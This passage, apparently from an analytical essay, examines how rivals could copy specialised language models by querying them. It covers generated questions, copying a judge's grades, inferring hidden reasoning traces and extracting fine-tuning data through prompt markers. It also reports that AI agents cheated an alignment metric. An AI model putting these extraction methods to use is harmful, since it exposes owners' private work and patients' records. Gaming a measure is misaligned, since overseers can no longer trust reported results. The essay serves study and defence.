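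They generated 4 million questions with answers this way, at $0.12 to $1.10 per thousand, and used 300,000 of them in most of their tests. To compare the method with *Self-Instruct*, they had the same Llama model write 100,000 examples by each method and fine-tuned the same 8-billion-weight base on each set. GPT-4 Turbo then judged each model's answers against its own, with an adjustment for length. The model trained on *Magpie* examples won 20.2 per cent of the comparisons, and the one trained on *Self-Instruct* examples won 7.2 per cent. The team found that most of the *Self-Instruct* questions stayed close to the patterns of the starting tasks.

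A further test suggests how much of this came from the questions themselves. The researchers had a different model, Qwen2-7B, answer a set of 300,000 *Magpie* questions. The win rate fell from 22.7 to 15.0 per cent, so the choice of answering model mattered. But it was still higher than the win rate from supervised fine-tuning alone on any of the public datasets they had used, including some with answers from GPT-4.

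The method works less well for skills that users rarely ask about. With the best 300,000 examples, the fine-tuned base won slightly more comparisons than Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (25.1 against 22.9 per cent), which had been trained on more than 10 million examples. But on school mathematics problems it scored 47.9 per cent to Meta's 71.7. More than half of the generated questions were requests for information, and few involved much reasoning. When the team added 150,000 questions on mathematics, code and reasoning, the mathematics score rose to 63.1. Adding more ordinary questions would probably have helped much less, since increasing the unfiltered examples from 300,000 to a million had raised the general win rate by only 2.5 points.

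Given only the opening marker, a specialised model writes questions from its own field. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote a programming task about email addresses, and Qwen2-Math wrote a problem about enlarging a rectangle. Anyone with a specialised model's published weights could generate typical questions for it this way. Some of the questions might match real training data, which would be a separate loss of secrecy. A customer of a closed model normally can't do this, because the provider's system inserts the markers. But the customer could generate questions with an open-weight model from the same field and put them to the closed one.

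### Follow-up questions

All these methods produce the full list of questions before the teacher answers any. Xu and colleagues also had their models generate a second question after seeing the first answer, but this made little difference. Scores on one test of difficult requests rose by 0.6 and 1.5 points for two versions of the data, while scores on the other test rose slightly for one version and fell slightly for the other. However, these were ordinary follow-ups that a user might ask, and nobody had chosen them to learn something about the teacher.

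An imitator who uses each answer to choose the next question could do much better. Suppose a lease reviewer has learned a special rule for leases that are longer than 20 years, include a break clause and involve a public body. If one lease in ten meets each condition, independently of the others, only one in 1,000 meets all three. Suppose also that the answer changes a little as each condition is met, perhaps by including an extra warning. The imitator can then search for one condition at a time, keeping those it has already found. Each search takes 29 questions for a 95 per cent chance of success, so 87 questions give about an 86 per cent chance (0.95³) of finding the whole rule. Asking at random takes about 1,950 questions for the same chance.

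This saving depends entirely on the partial clues. If the reviewer behaves normally until all three conditions hold, a follow-up question is no better than a fresh guess.

### Asking where the student is uncertain

*Active learning* is a family of methods in which a model helps choose its next training examples. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) points out that any of these methods that can make up its own questions can also be used to copy a model, even by someone who doesn't know what data the model normally handles.

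A common method is to ask the questions on which the student is least certain. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the student's probabilities, −Σ p · ln p. With two possible verdicts, the entropy is 0.69 if the student gives each 50 per cent, but 0.20 if it gives them 95 and 5 per cent, in which case the teacher's answer will probably add less.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgeStealer*, where they copied how GPT-5.4 marks answers from 1 to 10. With questions picked at random, the student came within one point of GPT-5.4's mark 57.2 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 58.2 per cent on another. Picking by uncertainty alone gave 58.2 and 56.7 per cent, no real improvement. Also selecting for variety and for signs of typical judging biases, such as a preference for longer answers, gave 59.1 and 61.0 per cent. These gains are small for a fairly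 elaborate procedure, which supports the view that having a suitable pool of questions matters more than choosing cleverly from it.

Uncertainty is also a poor guide to a private specialisation. A student that has never come across a company's special rule may be quite sure of the standard answer, and the method will then skip the questions that would correct it. Sun and colleagues also discarded the 10 per cent of questions least like the others, to avoid wasting the budget on unusual cases. This is sensible for general marking but unhelpful here, because a special rule may well apply only to unusual cases.

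### What a more capable questioner adds

There is only weak evidence that better models write better questions. In *Magpie*, a 70-billion-weight model and an 8-billion-weight one produced about equally useful data before filtering, with win rates of 21.7 and 22.0 per cent. After filtering, the larger model's data was ahead by 2.4 points, but that model had also written the answers, so the lead may have nothing to do with its questions. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) argues that small models are better than large ones at rewriting instructions into new ones.

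Greater capability should help an imitator more with knowing the field and interpreting the answers than with general fluency, which it probably doesn't lack. An experienced property lawyer who sees a lease reviewer flag the same harmless-looking clause twice will suspect a rule, think of three explanations and write three leases to distinguish between them. Someone without the training might notice nothing in the same two answers. A sufficiently capable model could automate the lawyer's work and repeat it thousands of times. That would be the way to raise the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, though none of these experiments measured how much a more capable questioner raises it.

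Having the teacher's base model also helps in choosing questions. A competitor of Harvey's could focus on the kinds of question where Tenet and Kimi K3 disagree, even without knowing which answer is better.

### Rules that no outsider would think of

A developer can train a model to behave differently whenever a secret phrase appears. If the phrase is four words picked at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and an imitator testing a million a second would need about 300 years to get through them all. A partly correct guess reveals nothing, and a more intelligent imitator can't guess any better because the words are random. Query inference therefore fails here, but the failure is commercially unimportant because customers who don't know the phrase don't benefit from the behaviour either.

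House rules are more of a problem for the imitator. For example, a property company that once had an accident, never made public, with a certain make of shared boiler might train its lease reviewer to send any lease for a building with that boiler to an engineer. An imitator has no reason to mention boilers, let alone that make. If one in 10 million of its questions mentioned that make by chance, finding the rule would take about 30 million questions. A more capable imitator would do little better, because nothing public points to the rule.

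Missing a great many such rules might damage a copy, even though missing one hardly would. If a company has 1,000 rules, and each affects one in 10,000 customer questions, nearly a tenth of those questions involve at least one rule. An outsider's copy could therefore look excellent in a demonstration and still fail regularly in use.

The company's customers come across these rules without trying, because the boilers are in their buildings. Records of their questions and the model's answers would therefore be far more useful to an imitator than the same number of invented questions. If a specialisation consists of private rules, an ordinary API account may not provide the wide-ranging access that Yudkowsky's argument requires, because the imitator can ask anything but still has to think of the right questions.

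### Copying a model's judgement

So far the imitator has asked the teacher to do the task. It can also write several answers itself and ask the teacher to grade them. It could then use these grades in place of contractors' ratings to train its own reward model.

*JudgeStealer* shows how few marks this may take. Sun and colleagues took questions from public collections, including Alpaca's, and got three answers to each from a pool of 25 language models. They bought 600 marks from GPT-5.4, one for each answer to 200 questions. The three marks for each question also show how its answers compare in pairs and rank overall, so the team could train the student on comparisons and rankings without paying for more queries. This works because capable judges are fairly consistent. Comparisons worked out from their marks agreed with their direct comparisons 89 per cent of the time. The whole procedure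 took little more than an hour with one small student, so it would be cheap on a rented server.

The table shows how often that student, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, agreed with two of its teachers. Each teacher's figures come from the question set on which that teacher was easier to copy overall.

| Agreement with the teacher | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same mark out of 10 | 36% | 54% |
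| Within one point | 61% | 73% |
| Same verdict on a pair of answers | 78% | 87% |
| Same ranking of three answers | 64% | 72% |

Sun and colleagues' best accuracy for marks, 73.3 per cent, counts any mark within one point as correct, which is a generous standard on a ten-point scale. The pairwise figures matter more for training, since reward models learn from comparisons. Larger students did better, and one with 32 billion weights agreed with GPT-5.4 on about 90 per cent of pairs from the Alpaca questions, compared with 77 per cent for the small one.

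The team also copied UniRRM, which is the closest thing in the study to a set of contractors' ratings because it is a dedicated reward model. The small student model agreed with UniRRM on 84 per cent of pairs and picked the same best answer 80 per cent of the time.

These results all measure how closely the copied judge matches the original. Sun and colleagues did not train a model with the copied judge as its reward. If they had, the model could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, since the judge is wrong about one pair in six.

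A commercial model's grades may also differ from the ratings used to train it. GPT-5.4 graded general answers for qualities listed in the prompt, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. If a competitor asked Tenet to grade a legal memo, the grade might not follow the rubrics that Harvey used in training. The coverage problem also remains, because the teacher's grades can reveal a preference about boilers only if one of the graded answers mentions a boiler.

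### Inferring the hidden reasoning

When a company hides its model's reasoning trace, an imitator can try to replace it. *Trace inversion*, a method Zhang and colleagues introduced in March 2026, supplies reasoning that could have led to the model's answer.

It starts with an open model whose traces anyone can read, such as DeepSeek-R1. The researchers collected R1's traces and answers for 10,000 questions and had another model shorten each trace into a summary. They then trained an *inversion model* to go the other way, from question x, summary b and answer y back to the trace t, by minimising

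L = −log p(t | x, b, y)

averaged over the examples. Next, they put 10,000 different questions to GPT-5 mini, collected its answers and summaries, and had the inversion model write a trace for each. Finally, they trained a student on the questions, the inferred traces and GPT-5 mini's answers.

The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 77.6 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent after training on the answers and summaries alone. The difference was larger on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. The table adds comparisons needed to interpret these results. R1-Distill is the smallest of R1's Qwen students, with 1.5 billion weights.

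| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% |
| The same, with traces inferred by a model trained on R1 | 77.6% | 42.3% |
| R1's own traces and answers | 79.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5 mini's output, with traces inferred by a model trained on R1-Distill | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| R1-Distill's own traces and answers | 63.2% | 19.7% |

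Much of the 21-point difference on MATH500 is there because training on short answers made the student worse. Trace inversion added only 6.4 points over the original student. Training on R1's traces, which are free and don't require GPT-5 mini, would have produced a slightly better student. So this part of the experiment doesn't show that any reasoning ability came from GPT-5 mini.

The results with R1-Distill are better evidence, because the inferred traces beat the open model's own traces by 10 points on MATH500 and 12 on JEEBench. GPT-5 mini's output therefore seems to have contributed something. This case is also more realistic for an imitator who wants to copy a model stronger than any with open traces. On a coding benchmark, however, the inferred traces left the student no better than before, or slightly worse.

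The inferred reasoning may differ from the teacher's, because many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. A model can find that 12 × 15 is 180 by adding 120 and 60 or by multiplying 6 by 30, and you can't tell which from the answer. The inversion model produces reasoning that R1 or R1-Distill would likely have written. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its guesses against GPT-5 mini's hidden traces. To make checking possible, Zhang and colleagues treated R1 as the teacher. The traces inferred with R1-Distill's help scored about 53 out of 100 for overlap in wording with R1's. That score is weak evidence about whether the steps were the same, since any two solutions to a problem share many words and symbols.

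Zhang and colleagues say the mismatch doesn't matter in practice as long as the student improves. That is reasonable for mathematics, where any valid route to the answer is good training, but less convincing when the developer has trained the model to follow a particular route. Suppose Harvey had taught Tenet to read the side letters in a merger file before the main agreement, because lawyers had often found problems there. Given the finished memo, an inversion model trained on public reasoning would generate a plausible way of reaching it, probably starting with the main agreement. The student would learn to write similar memos without learning to read the side letters first.

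## When the imitating model is the stronger one

A student that never learns to read the side letters first might still find the problems in them if its base model reads contracts well enough. Yudkowsky's argument covers rivals with a comparable or better base model, and a rival with a better one could end up with a better product than the one it copied.

Let t be the teacher's score on the specialised task, b the student's score before imitation, s its score afterwards, and c the score it would reach if it trained on correct answers instead. A *stronger student* has a base that is more capable in general than the teacher's, but b can still be below t. For example, a leading general model might score 60 on merger reviews while a smaller specialised model scores 80. The student then passes its teacher if s rises above 80. If b is already above t, imitation is worthwhile only if s is higher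 than b.

In most reported cases of copying, the imitating model is the weaker one. Alpaca's base was weaker than its teacher, and the Chinese developers that CNAS suspects of questioning American models are mostly trying to catch up with those models. Gudibande and colleagues found that weak bases limited their students, so the failures of such students provide little evidence about a student whose base is better than the teacher's.

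### Averaging out random mistakes

Suppose three models each judge whether a lease clause is enforceable. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With 11 such models, the majority would be right 92 per cent of the time. A student model that gets only one answer to each question can still benefit if the teacher's mistakes are random. Hundreds of answers about similar clauses push the student's weights toward the correct rule, while the mistakes push in different directions and partly cancel.

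*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified setting, that a student that perfectly imitates a group of experts can't outperform the best of them. The student gives each answer as often as the group does, so its average score equals the group's average, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. To do better, the student has to favour its most probable answer. If, in every chess position, the experts choose the right move 70 per cent of the time, a student that copies their frequencies is also right 70 per cent of the time, but one that always plays the most probable move is always right. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*; near zero, a model almost always picks its most probable token.

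Zhang and colleagues tested this by training separate small models on written records of human chess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, the models with the 1000 and 1300 limits played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the low temperature avoided a blunder.

The third model did not surpass its players. The researchers attribute this to stronger players' moves being less varied, which leaves fewer random mistakes to average out. The same may be true of a good commercial specialist model, whose remaining mistakes are probably less random than a beginner's.

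Averaging can also recover facts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on text that 100 simulated experts wrote about invented people and places. Each expert had only 20 per cent of the facts right and made random mistakes about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts had any given fact right, and the others made different mistakes, so the right answer appeared more often than any single wrong one. When only one company's model contains a private fact, there are no other experts to correct that model's mistakes about it.

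### Mistakes that do not cancel

Suppose instead that one clause in five contains a trap that all three models miss, and that each model is right 87.5 per cent of the time on the other clauses. Each still scores 70 per cent overall (0.8 × 0.875). The majority is right on 95.7 per cent of the ordinary clauses but on none of those with traps, so it scores 76.6 per cent overall. The majority can't score more than 80 per cent, however many such models the imitator adds.

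Many questions mislead different language models in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one of the models was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same company.

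An imitator that questions several leading models may gain less than their number suggests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the errors of n forecasts have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging the forecasts reduces the variance as much as averaging n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, that is about 1.2 independent forecasts.

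The same problem arises with a single teacher. If the student's base model absorbed a misconception from the same web pages as the teacher, training on the teacher's answers gives it no reason to change. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students on weaker models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers. The team also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they improve, which would make it harder for future students to correct their teachers' mistakes.

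### Beating a commercial service in a new field

Students have surpassed commercial teachers in practice. In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) sent financial texts to services that Google and IBM sold for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They trained a BERT student on the answers and tested it against human labels.

| Service questioned | Service's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
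|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 68.4% | 83.9% |
| IBM Cloud | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Both | not applicable | 89.8% |

The test contained only 396 texts, but gaps of 15 and 26 points are far too large to be due to chance. The queries fell within the services' free allowances. On translations of legal texts and the Koran, the students also beat the Google and Bing services they had learned from, though only by 0.3 to 1.6 BLEU points.

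In a controlled version, the team trained its own BERT teacher on film reviews and questioned it about financial texts. The teacher scored 74.9 per cent on those texts and a student with the same base scored 83.6, so a stronger base doesn't explain the result. The team attributes the gain to the student's practice on financial language, which the teacher had never seen in its training for the task.

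Using several teachers helped too. When the researchers divided the film reviews among four teachers, a student that learned from all of them scored 89.2 per cent on a related set of reviews, compared with 88.6 per cent for a student whose only teacher had been trained on all the reviews. The four teachers had learned from separate data, so their mistakes were probably less alike than those of today's leading models.

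The experiment supports the claim that a rival could copy a general service and outperform it in a field it was not built for. It is much weaker evidence that a rival could beat Harvey's Tenet at legal work. Xu and colleagues note that earlier students had not outperformed their teachers in the teachers' own field, and they advise companies to cover more fields for that reason.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

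A stronger student can also correct its teacher's mistakes by recognising the rule that the teacher was applying imperfectly. Suppose a teacher labels ten lease clauses. A simple rule about who pays for repairs fits nine of the labels, and the same rule with an odd exception fits all ten. The student's earlier training makes the simple rule 1,000 times as likely as the one with the exception, and the student assumes that the teacher gets one label in ten wrong. The tenth label is 9 times as likely under the rule with the exception (0.9 / 0.1), so the simple rule is still about 111 times as likely overall (1,000 / 9). The student therefore treats the tenth label as an error and does better than its teacher. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, but it can have a similar effect because a good base model makes some rules much easier to learn than others.

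This can be a disadvantage if the exception is a real house rule, such as the property company's rule about a certain boiler. The student would also mistake the first few examples of that rule for slips. Under the same assumptions, it needs four examples (9⁴ = 6,561) before a real rule becomes the more likely explanation. A better base could therefore make a student slower to learn the oddest parts of a specialisation.

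Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiments on stronger students. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much larger base on those labels. They then compared the result with the same large base trained on correct answers. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

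PGR = (s − t) / (c − t)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the student trained on correct answers 90, the PGR is 0.5. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of zero.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

- On 22 public language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40 per cent when teacher and student were closer in size.
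- When the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers human raters preferred, students usually recovered about 10 per cent.

The last task most closely resembles a rival copying a private specialisation, because the small teacher had learned from OpenAI's own ratings. Burns and colleagues considered the result poor because they wanted the student to reach its full potential. It would satisfy an imitator, since a PGR of zero means that the student performs as well as the specialised teacher, and 10 per cent means that it performs slightly better. But copying would be harder for an imitator than it was in this experiment, because the teacher labelled questions of exactly the kind it had trained on, and an outsider would have to work out what those are.

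More training on the teacher's answers can make a strong student worse. With unlimited data, the student would eventually reproduce the teacher's mistakes too. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to a related benefit of having few answers, which is that they are too few for the student to learn to reproduce its teacher exactly.

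Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. An imitator could use the same method, but would risk losing house rules that look like mistakes.

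### How much the teacher contributes

PGR measures progress from the teacher's score, so it can count what the student already knew as a gain from the teacher. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the teacher, a small Qwen model, scored 52.6 per cent on a set of multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. A much larger Qwen student scored 79.4 before any training, 86.0 after training on the teacher's answers, and 87.0 after training on correct ones. That gives a PGR of 0.97, but the student would have had a PGR of 0.78 before any training.

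Some of the remaining gain probably came from practice. The small Qwen model rose from 52.6 to 59.2 per cent when it trained on its own answers. A student with 8 billion weights scored 18.9 per cent on contest mathematics before training. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 26.0 with answers from a teacher that scored only 4.3, and to 26.8 with its own answers. The weak teacher seems to have added nothing the student couldn't have supplied itself. However, these are public skills, and a student could not produce a company's private judgements by training on its own answers.

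Uzunoğlu and colleagues improved the training by keeping only answers that were probably right. They trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from the teacher's internal activations, which an outsider can't see through an API. With this filter, the large student reached 87.1 per cent, about the same as when it was trained on correct answers. Two filters that an outsider could use, agreement between two teachers and a public reward model, gave 85.1 and 86.1 per cent, which was no real improvement on unfiltered answers.

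Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. For a simple linear student, the teacher's average squared error splits into a part E₁ that the student can represent and a part E₂ that it can't. The student inherits only E₁:

teacher's error = E₁ + E₂
student's error = E₁ + A

A is the error the student would have even with correct answers. The student therefore has a lower error than its teacher when E₂ is larger than A. If E₁ = 1, E₂ = 4 and A = 1, the teacher's error is 5 and the student's is 2. If E₁ = 4 and E₂ = 1 instead, both errors are 5.

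Language models are not linear students, so the formula is only a guide to how they behave. Li and Cai also prove that, in general, unlabelled questions and the teachers' answers are not enough to determine which teachers a student should trust, so the imitator also needs some correct answers. A rival copying a legal model would have to pay lawyers for at least a test set to know whether its student had improved on the teacher or merely disagreed with it.

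Better training methods might help stronger students further, and AI systems can search for such methods cheaply. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent a week on existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between a small Qwen teacher and a larger Qwen student. Claude agents then recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. The 97 per cent result may reflect one dataset more than stronger students in general. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat the measure, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

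### When a general model is already good enough

A developer with a much better base model may not need to imitate a specialised one. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from the company's own archives. GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI released the same month, did better on most of the public financial tests that researchers later used to compare the two.

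Something similar happened in medicine. Google's specialised medical model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later in 2023, researchers at Microsoft got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 with elaborate prompts and no further training. Both comparisons tested knowledge available in textbooks and public documents, and a larger general model had learned more of it.

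General models still do well on skills of this kind. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark for turning plain questions into database queries. The top score on the benchmark's public leaderboard is 82 per cent, but the strongest general models, such as Claude Fable 5, score a few points higher. People score about 93 per cent. Zhu and colleagues consider the leading models too expensive for companies that need huge numbers of queries, so a cheaper specialised model could still be the better product.

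Specialised models have also beaten older general ones. Willison (2025) described Shisa V2 405B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for Japanese. In its developers' tests, it beat GPT-4 and was about level with the newer GPT-4o on a Japanese conversation benchmark. The developers had to use GPT-4.1 as the judge because GPT-4 could no longer distinguish well between the best Japanese models. But GPT-4 was then two years old, and general models keep improving, so beating it is not strong evidence that a specialised model will stay ahead.

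### Bridgewater's investors

The hedge fund Bridgewater provides a clearer case of a specialisation that better general models lacked. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which a Bridgewater team wrote in June 2026, describes six routine tasks. They include deciding whether a news article would interest a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. The correct answers were the ones Bridgewater's investors gave.

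| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading general models, plain instructions | about 50% |
| Best general model, instructions written by experts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before fine-tuning | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after basic reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the full training | 84.7% |

According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*, Bridgewater's model made 30 per cent fewer mistakes than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best general model, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The investors had put as much of their judgement as they could into the instructions, and automatic methods for improving them added nothing. The newer GPT-5.4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2 and cost 43 per cent more.

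These results come from the companies' own evaluation, and Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used. Also, only Qwen was fine-tuned, and a stronger general model trained on the same labels might well have done better. The results therefore show the value of the investors' labels more clearly than any advantage of smaller models.

Bridgewater's first attempt is at least as informative for an imitator. The team initially bought labels from people who were not investment experts, and models trained on those labels did poorly. Qwen evidently could not work out what the investors would have said from its general knowledge of finance, probably because the labellers shared the same misunderstanding. For example, an article about a small company's stock market debut is plainly about finance, but it would not interest a Bridgewater investor who follows whole economies. If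 most labellers marked such articles as relevant, their mistakes would match one another and Qwen's own first guess.

To correct the labels at a reasonable cost, the team trained a model on them and sent experts only the examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. These mismatches helped the team find doubtful labels, but an investor still had to decide whether the prediction or the label was right.

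### What a stronger rival cannot replace

BloombergGPT and Bridgewater's model both drew on private material, but they differ in what makes an answer correct. Most questions about medicine or company finances have answers in textbooks and published accounts, so a better general model will tend to catch up with a specialist on them. But only Bridgewater's investors can say which articles interest them, so a rival's model could have far more knowledge of economics and still choose the wrong ones.

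Bridgewater's advantage would be much less secure if outsiders could question the model. News articles are easy to obtain, and each answer would reveal part of the investors' judgement, which is hard to replace otherwise but could be fairly easy to copy this way. A rival with a stronger base model could train on those answers, which are right far more often than GPT-5.5's, and might correct some of their random mistakes.

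Private facts and rare in-house rules are safer, because a better base model doesn't supply them. The owner can also fine-tune a newer base model on the same private data, which gives the specialised model many of the general improvements its rivals have. The data therefore stays valuable for longer than any one model trained on it.

A specialised model also has to keep up with the people it imitates. Carrigan, in *Will models fine-tuned to particular domains start consistently outperforming frontier models?*, quotes the *Financial Times* as suggesting that private records and specialist staff may make Bridgewater's gains more durable. He objects that professionals change how they work, while a fine-tuned model keeps the habits it learned. The owner therefore has to keep collecting new judgements and training on them. But a rival's copy would go out of date in the same way, and a rival without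 investors of its own would have to question the updated model again.

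## Whether questioning reveals the private training data

The owner of a specialised model may worry more about a rival exposing the private files used to train the model than about the rival collecting its answers. A hospital or law firm must keep its files confidential whether or not anyone copies its model. Questions can expose those files only through *memorisation*, which is when a model reproduces its training examples word for word or nearly so.

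### Behaviour, recipe and records

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 50,000 discharge notes so that it can draft new ones. The hospital has three things to keep secret. The *behaviour* is how the model drafts a note, such as always listing changes in medication first and warning about certain combinations of drugs. The *recipe* is the kinds of data the hospital used, such as twice as many notes on heart patients as on surgical ones, all corrected by senior doctors. The *records* are the notes themselves, including one about a Mrs Hill, who had taken an overdose.

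A competitor could copy the behaviour without learning anything about Mrs Hill. It would invent 10,000 patients, ask the model to write their discharge notes and train a student model on the notes. The student would list medication first and give the right warnings, although it had never seen a real patient's note.

A record can also leak when nobody is trying to copy the model. If someone types "Mrs Hill, 62, came in after" and the model adds "an overdose of sleeping tablets", that single answer has exposed a patient, although a competitor would learn almost nothing from it about drafting notes.

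An outsider may be able to guess parts of the recipe if, for instance, the model's answers are noticeably better for heart patients. The recipe is probably worth more to a competitor than any one record, because the competitor can use it to collect similar data elsewhere.

### Recovering fine-tuning data from open models

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested how much of its fine-tuning data a model will reproduce. They chose two models whose developers had published that data, so that they could check the output against it. One was OLMo 2, whose supervised fine-tuning used 939,000 examples, and the other was Open-Reasoner-Zero, a Qwen base model trained by reinforcement learning.

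The team extracted text from the models by giving them only the start of the prompt format, including the marker that opens the user's turn, and letting them continue. Developers generally introduce these markers during fine-tuning, so the team expected the markers to bring out fine-tuning data in particular. *Magpie* had used much the same method to generate questions, but left open whether those questions were real training data.

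The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. The usual method compares spelling. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and computes

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer text

Barbero and colleagues generated 100,000 texts with the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 and looked for the closest fine-tuning example to each. By the common standard of a similarity score of 0.9 or higher, the model had reproduced almost nothing.

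They then compared texts by meaning. An *embedding model* turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, which is 1 for identical texts. The team generated a million texts and counted those scoring above 0.95 as memorised, a threshold they chose by reading samples. They conservatively estimated that matching by spelling had missed at least nine tenths of the recoverable data.

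One example shows why the two measures differ so much. OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A fine-tuning example contains the same question and correct option, but all four wrong options have different numbers. The two texts score 0.70 for spelling and 0.99 for meaning. Both explanations write 12³ × 6⁴ as "(12)3 x 64", with the exponents flattened. Two independent writers would be unlikely to make the same mistake, although the text may also have been in the data from an earlier stage of training.

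Comparing meaning is the better test of what a competitor could gain, since a maths question with new wrong options is just as useful for training. It can be misleading about patient privacy, because two discharge notes about heart failure could score as very similar even if the name, age and address, which the hospital has to protect, were all different. The tenfold difference therefore reflects how much useful training material a model reveals, and is little guide to how many people could be identified.

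The model reproduced some training examples much more closely than others. It was especially likely to reproduce examples that resembled text from earlier stages of training, and problems that appeared in several versions. The rarest examples used to specialise a model may therefore be among the hardest to recover by questioning it.

More surprisingly, Barbero and colleagues found training questions repeated word for word among 100,000 texts generated by Open-Reasoner-Zero, including one about dividing two polynomials. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers, so it isn't obvious why it would make the questions more probable. The probability of some training questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model (once in 100 billion attempts) to 10⁻⁵ after training (once in 100,000). The researchers don't know what causes this. The finding matters for companies such as Harvey and Cursor,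 whose most expensive private material is the tasks they use in reinforcement learning.

### Training on the recovered data

The team next tested whether a competitor could use the generated examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model twice, once on the original examples and once on about 930,000 generated ones, which they had filtered with Google's Gemini 2.5. The generated examples were shorter and totalled 850 million tokens, compared with 1.3 billion for the originals.

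| Test | Original data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Facts about less familiar subjects (PopQA) | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TQA) | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |
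| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5% | 59.2% |

The scores are close on most tests, but some of those tests mainly measure what the base model had already learned. Almost any reasonable fine-tuning data would probably lead to equal scores on general knowledge. Following precise instructions depends much more on fine-tuning, and the model trained on the generated data scored 16 points lower on that. Barbero and colleagues suspect that their method produced too few examples of following precise instructions.

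They repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen base on 57,000 mathematics problems, used the resulting model to generate 57,000 problems, and trained a fresh copy of the base on those. The two models performed about equally well on four mathematics benchmarks.

Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation partly trains the student on the teacher's original data. That conclusion is fair where the generated examples closely match real ones. But the retraining results alone don't establish it, since a student can also learn from new questions that were never in the teacher's training set, as the *Magpie* experiments suggest. Which explanation is right matters much more to the data's owner than to the competitor, because only the first involves a leak.

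The attack requires control of the prompt format, which closed services normally don't give customers. Without it, a customer would have to make ordinary text work like a marker, which Barbero and colleagues consider harder but not necessarily impossible.

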